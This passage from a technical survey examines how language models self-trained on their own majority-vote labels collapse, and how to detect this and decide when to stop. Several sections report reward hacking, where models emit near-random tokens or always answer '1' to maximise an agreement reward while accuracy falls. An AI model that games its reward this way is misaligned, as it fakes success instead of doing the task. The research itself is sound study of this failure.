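Here the gap is the starting log-odds between the two leading answers, η is the size of each training step, and σ measures the noise in the votes. Φᶜ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. If the expression in brackets is 0.5, the runner-up wins 31% of the time. Making the steps a quarter as large raises the expression to 1 and lowers the runner-up's chance to 16%. With smaller steps, the outcome depends on more votes, so a single unlucky vote matters less.

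This formula fit real networks poorly. Hwang and colleagues could match the results only by assuming steps 12 to 40 times larger than the actual ones. The formula fails because the answers share parameters. When training pushes down an unpopular option C, it may also push down option A more than option B, so A can lose to B even if it was ahead. By measuring these interactions in the untrained model, they could predict the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. The experiments cover only single-letter answers with no reasoning before them, so the numbers may not apply to long solutions.

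The 30% figure for pool B is therefore too low. If the runner-up won one in five of the 70 close races, and was always the right answer, accuracy would end at 44%, still below the 46% at the start.

### Wrong majorities and unlucky votes

A voted label can be wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong, or because a small sample happened to favour another answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives the right one with probability ρ, and the number of samples m is odd. Let B be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that the vote goes against the most probable answer. The probability of a wrong label is then

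U = B + (1 − 2B)V

If the most probable answer is right, the label is wrong only when the vote is unlucky, so U = V. If the most probable answer is wrong, the label is right only when the vote is unlucky, so U = 1 − V. Sampling more answers makes V small:

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This bound is loose. For ρ = 0.6 and 25 samples it gives 61%, while the exact figure is 15%. The exact probabilities of a wrong label are:

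| Samples in the vote | Right answer at 60% | Right answer at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

Taking more samples per vote nearly eliminates the errors in the middle column and makes those in the last column nearly certain. As the number of samples grows, the share of wrong labels in a pool approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is wrong.

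The votes alone aren't enough to tell which column a question belongs to, because about 60 of 101 samples will agree in both cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can generally identify a wrong majority without outside information, such as a gold answer or a tool that checks the arithmetic. Their method therefore deals only with unlucky votes, by making more cautious updates on questions where the majority is weak. It matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

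Wang and colleagues' method did not prevent collapse in a model that was almost always wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started with an accuracy of 0.8% on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, and nearly all its voted labels were wrong throughout training. The average share of samples that agreed with the majority still climbed towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. The other three methods that Wang and colleagues tried with this model and these problems also collapsed.

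Ye and colleagues also found little benefit in larger votes. One version of their method averaged 34.4%, 34.7% and 34.4% across nine tests with 8, 16 and 64 samples per question, and each training step took five times as long with 64 samples as with 8. They suggest that a larger vote can strengthen agreement on a wrong answer. This fits the last column of the table, but the differences between the scores are too small to establish it.

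### How an error spreads between questions

In the pools, the questions didn't affect each other. In a real model, all the questions share parameters, so training on a vote for one question changes the answers to others, which can be useful. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks at whole batches to explain why training on votes often resembles training on gold answers. Wrong labels on different questions largely cancel out when they push the parameters in inconsistent directions, but they add up when they all push the same way.

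Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyses the harmful case with a small model. There are N questions, each with the possible answers + and −. The log-odds of + for question i are

z_i = u_i + λv

The parameter u_i affects only question i, while v affects all of them, with strength λ. In a language model, v could be anything that moves all the answers in one direction, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular number. On average, an update with step size η changes the log-odds by

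(η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ² F̄

F(z_i) is the push that question i gets from its own votes, and F̄ is the average push over all questions. With three samples per vote, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of +.

Suppose the model leans towards + on half the questions and towards − on the other half. Their pushes cancel, so F̄ is zero and v doesn't change. If a few votes then happen to shift v slightly towards + while the model is still undecided on the questions, those leaning towards + push a little harder than before, and those leaning towards − push a little less. F̄ becomes positive, which shifts v further. This continues as long as the model's probability on the typical question is between 0.21 and 0.79. Outside that range, the model is confident enough in its answers to damp a small shift.

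The outcome depends on which process is faster. Each question gets only 1/N of the training signal for itself, so a larger pool takes longer to settle. The shared parameter gets the signal from every question, and its growth rate doesn't depend on N. Adding questions therefore gives a shared error more time to grow. If δ is the size of the initial shift, a is the starting confidence in log-odds, and F* is the largest value of F, collapse sets in at about

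N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the threshold was about 536 questions. Accuracy stayed near its starting level in smaller pools but fell to chance in larger ones, as all the questions converged on one answer. Ding developed the theory to explain why He and colleagues found that training was stable on up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more. In reward hacking, the model raises its reward without doing the task.

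Ding then trained a small network to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version, designed to cancel any shift common to all questions, never collapsed. When Ding added a shared parameter to that version, the collapses returned. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least on a toy task. The theory is weaker at forecasting collapse. In 71% of cases, a simulation based on measurements of the starting network correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse. When it was wrong, it usually predicted too few collapses.

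To try to fix this, Ding added a bonus for using both answers equally often. The network then kept its answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers followed some other pattern in the digits, unrelated to the sums. Varied answers therefore don't prove that the loop is working properly.

Hwang and colleagues saw a milder form of this in language models. When they trained on 64 questions together, the model settled on the initially leading answer for 68% of them, compared with 83% when they trained on each question separately. Questions that settled early kept pushing the others towards the same answers.

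The product-attribute experiment also went worse with a larger pool. Its small vision-language model had an accuracy of 75.1% before self-training on the consensus labels. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* gives the results for different numbers of unlabelled product listings:

| Unlabelled listings | Fine-tuned on consensus answers | Trained to prefer consensus answers |
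|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.5% | 81.6% |
| 2,000 | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| 3,000 | 73.0% | 84.0% |
| 4,000 | 73.1% | 85.2% |
| 5,000 | 66.0% | 85.7% |

The table compares pool sizes, not rounds, so it can't confirm the paper's suggestion that early mistakes grew from round to round. The last column shows results from direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to raise the probability of a consensus answer relative to a dissenting one. That method also took its labels from the model's own consensus, but its results improved steadily, so wrong labels alone can't explain the decline, and how the model learned from them must also have mattered.

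### Early gains followed by collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran the loop long enough to see both the gains and the collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, sampling 32 solutions per question and rewarding those that agreed with the majority. For comparison, they trained the model with gold answers. They tested it on competition problems outside the training data.

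At first, self-training and training with gold answers gave similar results. At its best, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate as the starting model. On two of the three training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of the model trained with gold answers. On the third set, DAPO, which contains about 17,400 harder problems, the self-trained model's accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with gold answers kept improving slowly. The self-trained model's accuracy fell in a similar way on one of the easier sets after more than two passes through the data.

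During the collapse on DAPO, the agreement reward suddenly jumped, and so did the KL divergence from the starting model. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found strings of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Always giving the same answer maximizes the reward, because the reward measures how often the model's answers agree with each other.

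They then took the labels from a frozen checkpoint. The starting model voted on every question once, and they trained the model on the stored results without updating them. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that with changing labels. The stability probably came from the stored labels differing from question to question, so a model that gave one answer to everything would match few of them. Freezing the labels breaks the feedback but doesn't correct the labels, so the 40 wrong majorities in pool A would still be in the training data.

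Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in accuracy when they trained on just the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. They suspect that the model quickly settles on its answers to a small set and then stops updating, whereas a large set keeps supplying new questions on which any shortcut to agreement earns reward. Their explanation is close to Ding's.

### The answer "1"

Ye and colleagues recorded a collapse in more detail. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 maths problems with eight solutions per problem. A solution could earn one point for agreeing with the majority and one for putting its answer in the required format. During training, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, almost the maximum of 2, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the last 50 steps, nearly every answer was "1". About 2.4% of the gold answers are 1, so those are probably the only questions the model still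 got right.

Random errors in the labels would not all have pointed to the same number. Ye and colleagues explain the collapse with a formula for the score of answer k to question x:

score of k = w_k · h(x) + b_k

The vector h(x) is the network's internal representation of the question and the reasoning so far, and w_k is a set of weights for answer k. The term b_k is the same for every question. When "1" wins a vote on one problem, the update raises b for "1", which makes "1" more probable on all the other problems, where it can then win more votes. The term b_k plays the same role as Ding's shared parameter v.

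The reasoning changed much less than the answers. When asked for the sum of two values in one problem, the model correctly worked out −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then gave 1 as its final answer. The KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply on the answer tokens but only slowly on the reasoning. Training also penalised divergence at every token, so the model could reach agreement with a smaller penalty by changing a short answer than by changing a long solution.

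Ye and colleagues' remedy, outcome masking, leaves the answer tokens out of the update. Agreement between answers still determines the reward, but the reward changes only the probability of the reasoning. Their full method, OM-GRPO, also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with each answer's share of the vote and adds answers the model gives after comparing pairs of its own solutions. With this method, the same small model's validation accuracy rose from 53.0% to 64.4% and ended at 63.7%. When they removed only the masking, the collapse came back.

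Partial masking also kept training stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update. With half, accuracy slowly declined, and with three quarters it quickly collapsed. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, degraded less without the remedy. With plain majority voting, it improved from 76.3% to 79.8% before falling to 75.1%. With OM-GRPO, it peaked at 80.6% and ended close to that.

Ye and colleagues prove that, with masking, training can no longer directly raise the probability of an answer. They also argue that masking forces the model to improve its reasoning, but the proof doesn't show this. If most solutions to the restaurant question leave out the appetiser, $96 still wins the vote, and those solutions still get the reward. Masking guards against an answer spreading to unrelated questions, but it doesn't detect when the majority is wrong on a single question.

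### How this differs from "model collapse"

Several of these papers call the failure "model collapse". Shumailov and colleagues used that name in 2024 for a different process, in which each generation of a model trains on text that the previous generation produced. Ding calls the two failures related but distinct.

Model collapse in their sense can arise from sampling alone. Suppose 1% of the documents that a model generates contain a rare expression. A sample of 100 documents will miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the next model trains only on a sample that misses it, that model can't learn the expression or pass it on. The expression's share stays at 1% on average, because sampling doesn't favor common expressions. But in any one chain of models the share drifts by chance and stays at zero once it gets there, so after enough generations much of the variety is gone.

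Majority voting favours the leading answer in every round, so an error can become fixed without a long series of accidents. Larger samples slow the loss of variety, since a sample of 1,000 documents would miss the rare expression only about four times in 100,000. A larger vote, however, makes a wrong leading answer more certain to become the label. In the same loop, voting can concentrate the model's answers on the leading one while sampling loses an unusual but valid way of solving a problem because no solution in that round happened to use it.

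## Deciding when to stop: the falling value of later rounds and the signs of failure

Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts greedily and, once refitted on those labels, reproduces all of them. The second round then has the same targets as the first, so another refit can only raise the model's confidence in them. If 150 of the labels were wrong, they stay wrong in every later round.

A near-perfect fit has almost the same effect. With greedy labels and an unchanged prompt, the next round changes exactly the labels that the refitted model fails to reproduce. A model that reproduces 99.5% of its pseudo-labels will change five labels in 1,000. Accuracy on the pseudo-labels can therefore be used to predict how many labels will change in the next round, but not whether the changes will be right.

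Later rounds can still help if something breaks this circle. The refitted model may generalise from correctly labelled items and correct an isolated wrong label on a similar one. Each round may add new inputs, which the improved model labels better than the first model would have. New samples may include a solution that earlier rounds missed. A signal from outside the model, such as a gold answer or the output of a program, may also separate good labels from bad ones. On a fixed pool of inputs, once the model reproduces its own labels and all its samples match them, only the outside signal can still help.

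### What later rounds have added

Researchers met this problem early in part-of-speech tagging. Two studies from 1994 used hidden Markov models, which assign a probability to each tag given the previous tag, and to each word given its tag. The models started from hand-tagged text or a dictionary and were then trained on untagged text with Baum–Welch re-estimation, which is soft EM for this kind of model. In *Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model*, Merialdo found that re-estimation could make a tagger worse if the tagger had started with plenty of hand-tagged text. Tagging more text by hand was a better use of effort.

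Elworthy, in *Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?*, found three patterns:

- Classical: accuracy keeps rising from round to round, apart from small dips.
- Early maximum: accuracy rises for a few rounds and then falls.
- Initial maximum: the starting model is the best one, and every round of re-estimation makes it worse.

A weak starting model can produce the classical pattern, while a strong one tends to give the initial maximum when the hand-tagged text closely resembles the text that needs tags. The likelihood rises in all three cases, as EM guarantees, so it can't be used to distinguish them. These experiments used soft labels, so hard labels can't be the only cause of a decline. Elworthy's conclusions broadly agree with Merialdo's.

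Language models show a similar pattern even when every label is checked against a gold answer. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) introduced ReST-EM, which resembles STaR but samples many solutions per problem and trains on all the correct ones. On competition mathematics, most of the gain came in the first round and later gains were small. On programming problems, accuracy on new problems fell in the second round, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. This is ordinary overfitting, and the programming set had fewer problems than the mathematics set.

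*Better, Faster* compares several such methods over three rounds, with three sizes of Qwen2.5 on medical questions and GSM8K. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| ReST-EM | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| Preference training on right and wrong solutions | 62.5 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| The paper's own method, with fine-tuning | 62.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 |

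ReST-EM gained 4.7 points in the first round, 1.9 in the second and 0.7 in the third. Three rounds still worked better than one round with the same total number of samples. Drawing ten solutions per question in each of three rounds gave 69.7%, whereas drawing all 30 from the starting model and training once gave 67.4%. The improved model solved questions that the starting model had missed, and ReST-EM used the gold answers to select those solutions.

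*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports on a loop that had both new inputs and an outside signal. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote its own tasks, and an interpreter (software that runs code) supplied the labels. Three separate runs each took an exam of 889 items, none of which the starting model could answer. Together the runs scored as follows:

| Round | Correct answers | Newly right | Newly wrong |
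|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 103 | 0 |
| 2 | 172 | 95 | 26 |
| 3 | 209 | 103 | 66 |

The net gain fell from 103 items to 69 to 37 because the model lost more items each round, while still learning about 100 new ones. In a rerun with four lineages, only one improved in all three rounds. Another got worse in the third round, one had later changes too small to distinguish from chance, and one had no round accepted after the first.

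### Why the gains shrink

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how a model can improve by training on its own outputs when this can't add information to the model. They answer that some of the information a model already contains is hard to extract. Finding the most probable response to a prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient method is known, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. One can therefore draw N responses, keep the one with the highest probability under the model, and train on it. After this process, which they call sharpening, the model needs only one sample to get what previously took N.

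On this account, the loop reaches its limit once the trained model always gives the response that the starting model scores highest, because there is no search left to save. The quality of that response depends on how well the model's scores track correctness. In a test with Phi-3.5-mini on mathematics problems, correct solutions had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, keeping the most probable of 50 responses often beat greedy decoding.

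The starting model must also produce good responses often enough for sampling to find them, a condition that Huang, Block and colleagues call coverage. If the best response has a probability of 1%, 50 samples include it about 40% of the time and 300 samples about 95% of the time. If its probability is one in a million, self-training by filtering will almost never find it. The same researchers prove that reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement if it deliberately explores unusual responses, which ordinary voting doesn't do.

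He et al. show how quickly sharpening slows in reinforcement learning that rewards the majority answer and penalises divergence from the current model, with β as the strength of the penalty. If each round reached its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 60% probability would rise to 80%, 92%, 97% and 99% over four rounds, gains of about 20, 11, 5 and 2 points. Real updates move the model only part of the way to each optimum, but their gains shrink in the same pattern. The same calculation applies when the majority answer is wrong. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes.

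The generation-verification gap, the subject of *Mind the Gap* (2024), is another way to see the limit. It measures how much a model's outputs improve when the model judges them itself and keeps only those it rates highly. Suppose a model produces 100 solutions, 60 of them right, and it rejects 30 of the 40 wrong ones and accepts the rest. Filtering leaves 70 solutions, 86% of them right. If training on these makes the model produce solutions in the same proportions, its remaining errors are all of the kind it accepts. The filter then removes nothing, so the gap is zero after one round, with 14% of the solutions still wrong.

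The gap can also be negative from the start. On GSM8K, with a multiple-choice format for the model's judgement, *Mind the Gap* reports a relative gap of 7.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 but −6.1% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Filtering by the larger model's own judgement would have made its training data worse. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the gap was 1.8% for the smaller model and 1.7% for the larger one. Measuring the gap before training takes only a few hundred gold-labelled questions.

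### Passing the starting model's vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, report that models self-trained on majority votes exceeded the accuracy of the starting model's vote, which would be the ceiling if training only sharpened the model. For each question in a benchmark, they drew 64 answers, took the majority as the label, and used reinforcement learning to reward agreement with it. The labels changed as the model changed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With a smaller model on the AMC, average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above that of the starting model's vote.

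Sharpening can explain nearly all of the AIME result. The first votes were right on 37% of the questions, so a model that only learned to repeat them would have scored 37%, which is about one problem in 30 below the actual 40.2%. The AMC result needs another explanation.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues describe an effect they call a "lucky hit". Even when the voted label is wrong, most wrong answers differ from it, so they correctly get a reward of zero. On the AIME, 92% of the rewards were right at the start, although only 37% of the labels were. The most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the samples, so the errors were widely scattered.

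But 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model was wrong about 87% of the time. Giving every answer a reward of zero would have made about 87% of the rewards correct and taught the model nothing. The few wrong rewards also count the most. Suppose that 5 of 32 samples give a wrong majority answer, 2 give the right answer and 25 give various other wrong answers. Then 78% of the rewards are correct. With GRPO, the five majority samples each get a weight of +2.32, and all the others get −0.43, including the two with the right answer. The update pushes the model towards a wrong answer and away from the right one. As the model comes to agree on that wrong answer, the rewards that were correct by accident disappear too, because all the samples then match the wrong label.

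Transfer between questions is a better candidate. If training on correctly labelled questions improves the model elsewhere, some wrong majority answers will become right, and relabelling will pick up the corrections. He et al. tested what happens without this transfer by training a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. The greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its first answer.

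They then trained the model on one problem at a time, using problems it mostly got wrong, and found that its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. This is evidence of transfer, but the two test problems were easy cases, because the model had also corrected both in the earlier experiment when it trained on them alone. Its most confident samples on them were usually right. They also trained the model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and its accuracy on other competition problems still rose.

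Correct labels can't explain that last gain. One possibility is that the starting model had a weakness unrelated to mathematics, which almost any training of this kind would repair. The breakdown of MATH-500 by difficulty in *TTRL* points the same way, at least for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

| Difficulty | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 | 624 |
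| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 | 783 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 | 985 |

The starting model did worse on the easiest problems than on those of levels 2 to 4, and its solutions to the easiest problems were the longest. Many of those solutions probably reached the 3,072-token limit without giving a usable answer. Learning to stop and state the result would raise accuracy most on easy problems, where the largest gains did occur. It would also improve later votes, because more samples would contain an answer.

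So models can exceed the accuracy of their starting vote, which is a strict ceiling only when questions don't affect each other. It remains unclear how much of the excess comes from better mathematics and how much from tidier output. Training also didn't help in every case. The same 7-billion-parameter model slipped from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Other models started with so few correct answers that voting could do little, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on the AIME.

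### How long to train, and from which weights

The length of each round matters as well as the number of rounds. Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) compared rounds of 3, 10 and 50 epochs (passes through the data) in *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*. Their model turns text into speech, given a label for the emotion of the sentence or for the words to emphasise. They trained it on a small labelled set, let it label the remaining recordings, and continued training on both.

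With 50 epochs, the pseudo-labels got worse. When 1% of the emphasis data had gold labels, their F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at most 1) fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. The emotion labels ended up worse than the first model's at every size of labelled set. Ten epochs gave the most consistent results, though three sometimes did better in late rounds.

The argument about perfectly fitted labels predicts that progress will stop, so it doesn't explain why the labels got worse. Sanders and colleagues label a recording by searching for the label with which the synthesiser best reproduces it. If long training on wrong labels teaches the synthesiser to produce good speech whatever the label, the search has little basis for choosing one label over another. They designed the 50-epoch setting partly to look for this kind of shift, but did not isolate it as the cause.

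The useful number of rounds also differed between tasks. Nearly all the improvement for emotion came in the first round, while emphasis improved more slowly over many rounds. A number of rounds that worked on one task is therefore a poor guide to another. With gold labels for 0.5% of the emotion data, self-training never began to improve the model, and with 20% it no longer helped on either task.

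Each refit can start from the latest model or the original one. *Better, Faster* fine-tunes from the base model each time, as STaR did, because repeatedly fine-tuning the same weights overfits. Sanders and colleagues continue from the latest weights during the loop, then discard them and train a new model from scratch on the labels from the round that did best on held-out data. When 5% of the emotion data had gold labels, listeners preferred this new model to one trained on first-pass labels, with an estimated win rate of 63%, but they had no preference when only 1% did.

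A restart resets the weights but keeps whatever has built up in the labels. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) tested these effects separately, using a method that trains a model on its own sampled solutions without checking the answers. The trained model scored 65.0% on MATH-500 when the solutions came from the model as it evolved, and 40.7% when they kept coming from the starting model. The researchers then froze the evolved model and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on its solutions. The copy scored within 0.2 points of the evolved model, with an uncertainty of just under two points either way, so nearly all the improvement carried over through the solutions.

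The fresh copy's advantage also looks like sharpening. It beat the student of the starting model by 24 points on single answers, but by only 1.2 points on the share of problems with at least one right answer among eight samples. The 1.2-point difference could be due to chance.

Damage also passes between generations through the training text. *Break Step* (2026) fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model in every generation on 2,100 continuations written by the previous generation's model. The models still lose variety in their vocabulary, some much faster than others. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) also restarts from the base model in each of its ten generations, to separate damage caused by the data from drift in the weights.

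*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) carries the weights over between rounds instead of restarting. It avoids training repeatedly on the same pool by generating new problems each round and removing duplicates of old ones. The labels come from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. This is meant to let only improvements that persist across batches reach the teacher, but persistent mistakes will reach it too. Restarting is a sensible default for fine-tuning on a fixed pool, where it has little downside and prevents one kind of overfitting, but it doesn't protect against wrong labels.

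### Readings that rise in success and failure

The numbers that a training run reports by default are mostly measures of sharpening. On a single question, as Wang and colleagues pointed out, agreement can't tell a right majority from a wrong one. The same holds for whole runs:

| Reading | In a run that went well | In a run that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement reward | Rose to nearly 1 on 32 problems (He and colleagues) | Kept rising on about 17,000 problems while accuracy fell (He and colleagues) |
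| Entropy | Fell while accuracy matched training on gold answers (He and colleagues) | Fell as the model repeated itself (He and colleagues) |
| Length of solutions | Fell by 73% on the easiest problems as accuracy rose (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues) | Fell as the model cut its answers short (He and colleagues) |

The failures in the right-hand column came from different rewards. A reward equal to the probability of the whole solution favours short texts, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. A reward for low average entropy favours repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. Majority voting declined more slowly than either. A sudden change in length is a reason to check the outputs, but as the table shows, it isn't proof of failure.

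The starting entropy doesn't help much either. In He and colleagues' comparison of two model families, the base models started with higher entropy than the versions with further training, yet collapsed sooner. Divergence from the starting model is somewhat more informative, but the stable and unstable runs differed only by a factor of about two, which is little to base a warning on. After 600 steps, divergence was 0.057 for a model trained on 32 problems, which stayed stable, and about twice that for one trained on 512, which didn't.

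He and colleagues also propose the "model collapse step", the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that gold answers would give. In short runs with aggressive settings, seven models reached it after between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer gained more from later training with gold answers. The measure can therefore be used to choose a starting model with about a fifth of the compute of full training. They write that it requires no gold labels, but the step is defined by comparing rewards with gold answers, so a user would need some of these or a substitute.

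### What a gold set can show

A few hundred held-out items with gold labels give much better information, within the limits of sampling error. If accuracy is p on n items, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 80% on 400 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points, so its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 76% to 84%.

Comparing two rounds on the same items is more precise, because most items come out the same way both times. What matters is how many the new model fixes and how many it breaks. If it fixes 20 of 400 and breaks 12, accuracy rises by 2 points, and the standard error of the difference is roughly √(20 + 12) / 400, or 1.4 points. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur about 22% of the time if fixing and breaking were equally likely. When 8% of items change between rounds, the standard errors are:

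| Gold items | One accuracy of 80% | Difference between two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,600 | 1.0 point | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

For a gain of 0.7 points, like ReST-EM's in its third round, to be two standard errors above zero, the gold set would need about 6,500 items. A smaller set can be used to detect a collapse, but not to distinguish a slightly useful round from a slightly harmful one.

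The share of changed items that went from right to wrong is worth recording even when the net change is unclear. In the runs of *The Frontier Must Grow*, this share was zero in the first round, 21% in the second and 39% in the third. At 50%, a round introduces as many errors as it fixes.

Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, often gives an earlier warning. Suppose a model starts with 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 82%, and after two rounds has 81% accuracy and 95% confidence. On 400 items, the change in accuracy is within sampling error, but the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 2 points to 14, far more than sampling error would produce. When answers are chosen by a vote over several samples, the share of samples that give the winning answer can serve as a measure of confidence. Calibration is best checked separately on the items with the highest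 confidence, since a rule that filters labels by confidence would keep those.

Eight samples per gold item give three more measures: the average accuracy, the accuracy of the vote, and the share of items with at least one right answer. In pool A of the previous section, these started at about 48%, 60% and 98%, and all three ended at 60%. The gap between the first two shows how much sharpening can still raise the average, while the fall in the third shows how many items no longer get any right answers in eight samples. Once the average matches the vote, more rounds on the same pool will add little unless the vote itself is improving.

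Two measurements need no gold labels. The first is the percentage of questions to which the model gives its most common answer. In a pool of mathematics problems where no answer should account for more than about 3%, a rise to 8% is a strong sign that the model is converging on a single answer, as in the collapses described earlier. This measurement is less informative when there are only two labels, because the model's answers can be balanced between them and still be wrong.

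The number of labels that change between rounds also helps in deciding when to stop. If almost none change, the loop has converged and can stop, although the labels may still be wrong. If the number rises again after falling, the model is probably drifting, and the changed items are the ones to check by hand.

The choice of gold items matters as much as their number. *Better, Faster* tested a 7-billion-parameter model over three rounds of preference training on GSM8K. Accuracy on GSM8K was 91.4%, 92.0% and 91.9%, but accuracy on medical questions, which were not part of the training, fell from 52.6% to 48.4% and then 41.3%. Testing only on school mathematics would not have revealed this 11-point loss. With the paper's own form of preference training, which also carried the weights over from round to round, medical accuracy stayed at about 53.5%, so continued training does not inevitably cause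 the loss.

### A stopping rule

The following rule uses these readings:

1. Before the first round, set aside two groups of gold-labelled items that never enter training. Add a few items from other tasks that the model must still be able to do. Score the starting model on the first group.
2. After every round, save the model and count the items it has fixed and broken.
3. Stop at once if one answer's share of the pool jumps, or if confidence runs ahead of accuracy by several points more than at the start.
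4. Otherwise, stop after two rounds in a row without a new best score.
5. Go back to the earliest model that scores within one standard error of the best, counting the starting model as a candidate.
6. Score the chosen model once on the second group, and report that figure.

The starting model is included because the right number of rounds is zero in Elworthy's "initial maximum" pattern. When several models score about the same, the earliest is preferable because later ones tend to be more overconfident and have no demonstrable advantage. The second group is needed because picking the highest of several scores favours lucky ones. If five equally good models are scored on 400 items, and the difference between any two has a standard error of 1.4 points, the highest score will be about 1.2 points too high on average.

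The rule will sometimes stop training too soon and sometimes too late. On 400 items, a round with a true gain of 2 points will appear to gain nothing about one time in ten, and a round with a true gain of 0.7 points about one time in three. Waiting for two bad rounds reduces the risk of stopping too soon, but it means training past the peak. Where progress is slow, as with word emphasis in speech, even two rounds may be too few.

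Checks at the end of each round can also come too late. In He and colleagues' experiments, one Llama base model had collapsed by step 40, well within a single pass through the data, so reinforcement learning needs a check every few dozen steps. More frequent checks make it more likely that a random dip will trigger the rule, so the thresholds in step 3 have to be based on the normal variation in an earlier run. Nobody has established values that work across tasks.

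The rule requires 800 gold labels, in two groups of 400, and Merialdo's result raises the question of whether they would be more useful as training data. A fair test is to fine-tune the starting model on half of them and see whether self-training beats that. The rule also doesn't correct errors present from the first round, because going back to an earlier model restores that model's mistakes along with its better calibration. And it can detect failures only on the kinds of item that somebody managed to label. If people labelled the easy questions and left the hard ones in the pool, accuracy on the gold set can hold steady while the model's labels on the hard questions get worse.

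## Limiting the damage: selection, abstention, fixed teachers and outside checks

Reverting to an earlier model undoes the harm of later rounds but leaves the starting model's mistakes in place. Thresholds and abstention rules remove doubtful pseudo-labels but add no information, and updating the teacher more slowly only delays the feedback from new labels. Overturning an answer that most of the model's samples agree on requires outside evidence, such as the output of a program or some gold labels.

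### Confidence thresholds

The simplest filter keeps a pseudo-label only if its probability is above a set threshold. Suppose a model labels 1,000 items and gets 800 right, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps 600 of the right labels and 50 of the wrong ones. The share of wrong labels in the training set falls from 20% to 7.7%, but the filter discards 350 items.

The 50 remaining errors are the ones the model was most confident in, and they may have a common cause. If they are all restaurant bills where the model left out the appetiser, the threshold has probably discarded correct but less confident answers to similar bills. The model is then refitted on a training set that is more accurate overall but less accurate for bills, with hardly any of them labelled correctly.

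A fixed threshold also gets looser over time, because training on hard labels raises the model's confidence. After a few rounds, the same threshold might keep 790 right labels and 180 wrong ones, an error rate of 18.6%, almost back to the original 20%. Keeping a fixed share of the pool, such as the most confident 10%, prevents this drift but doesn't remove confident errors, which stay near the top of the ranking.

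### Withholding a label when the vote is scattered

When labels come from a vote, the share of samples that agree takes the place of the probability. Plain majority voting has no minimum share, so an answer with 10% of the samples becomes the label if every other answer has less. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that GRPO makes this worse. As described earlier, if a share f of the samples agrees with the label, each of them gets the weight

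√((1 − f) / f)

The weakest majorities therefore get the largest positive weights:

| Agreeing share f | Weight of each agreeing sample | Total push (f × weight) |
|---|---|---|
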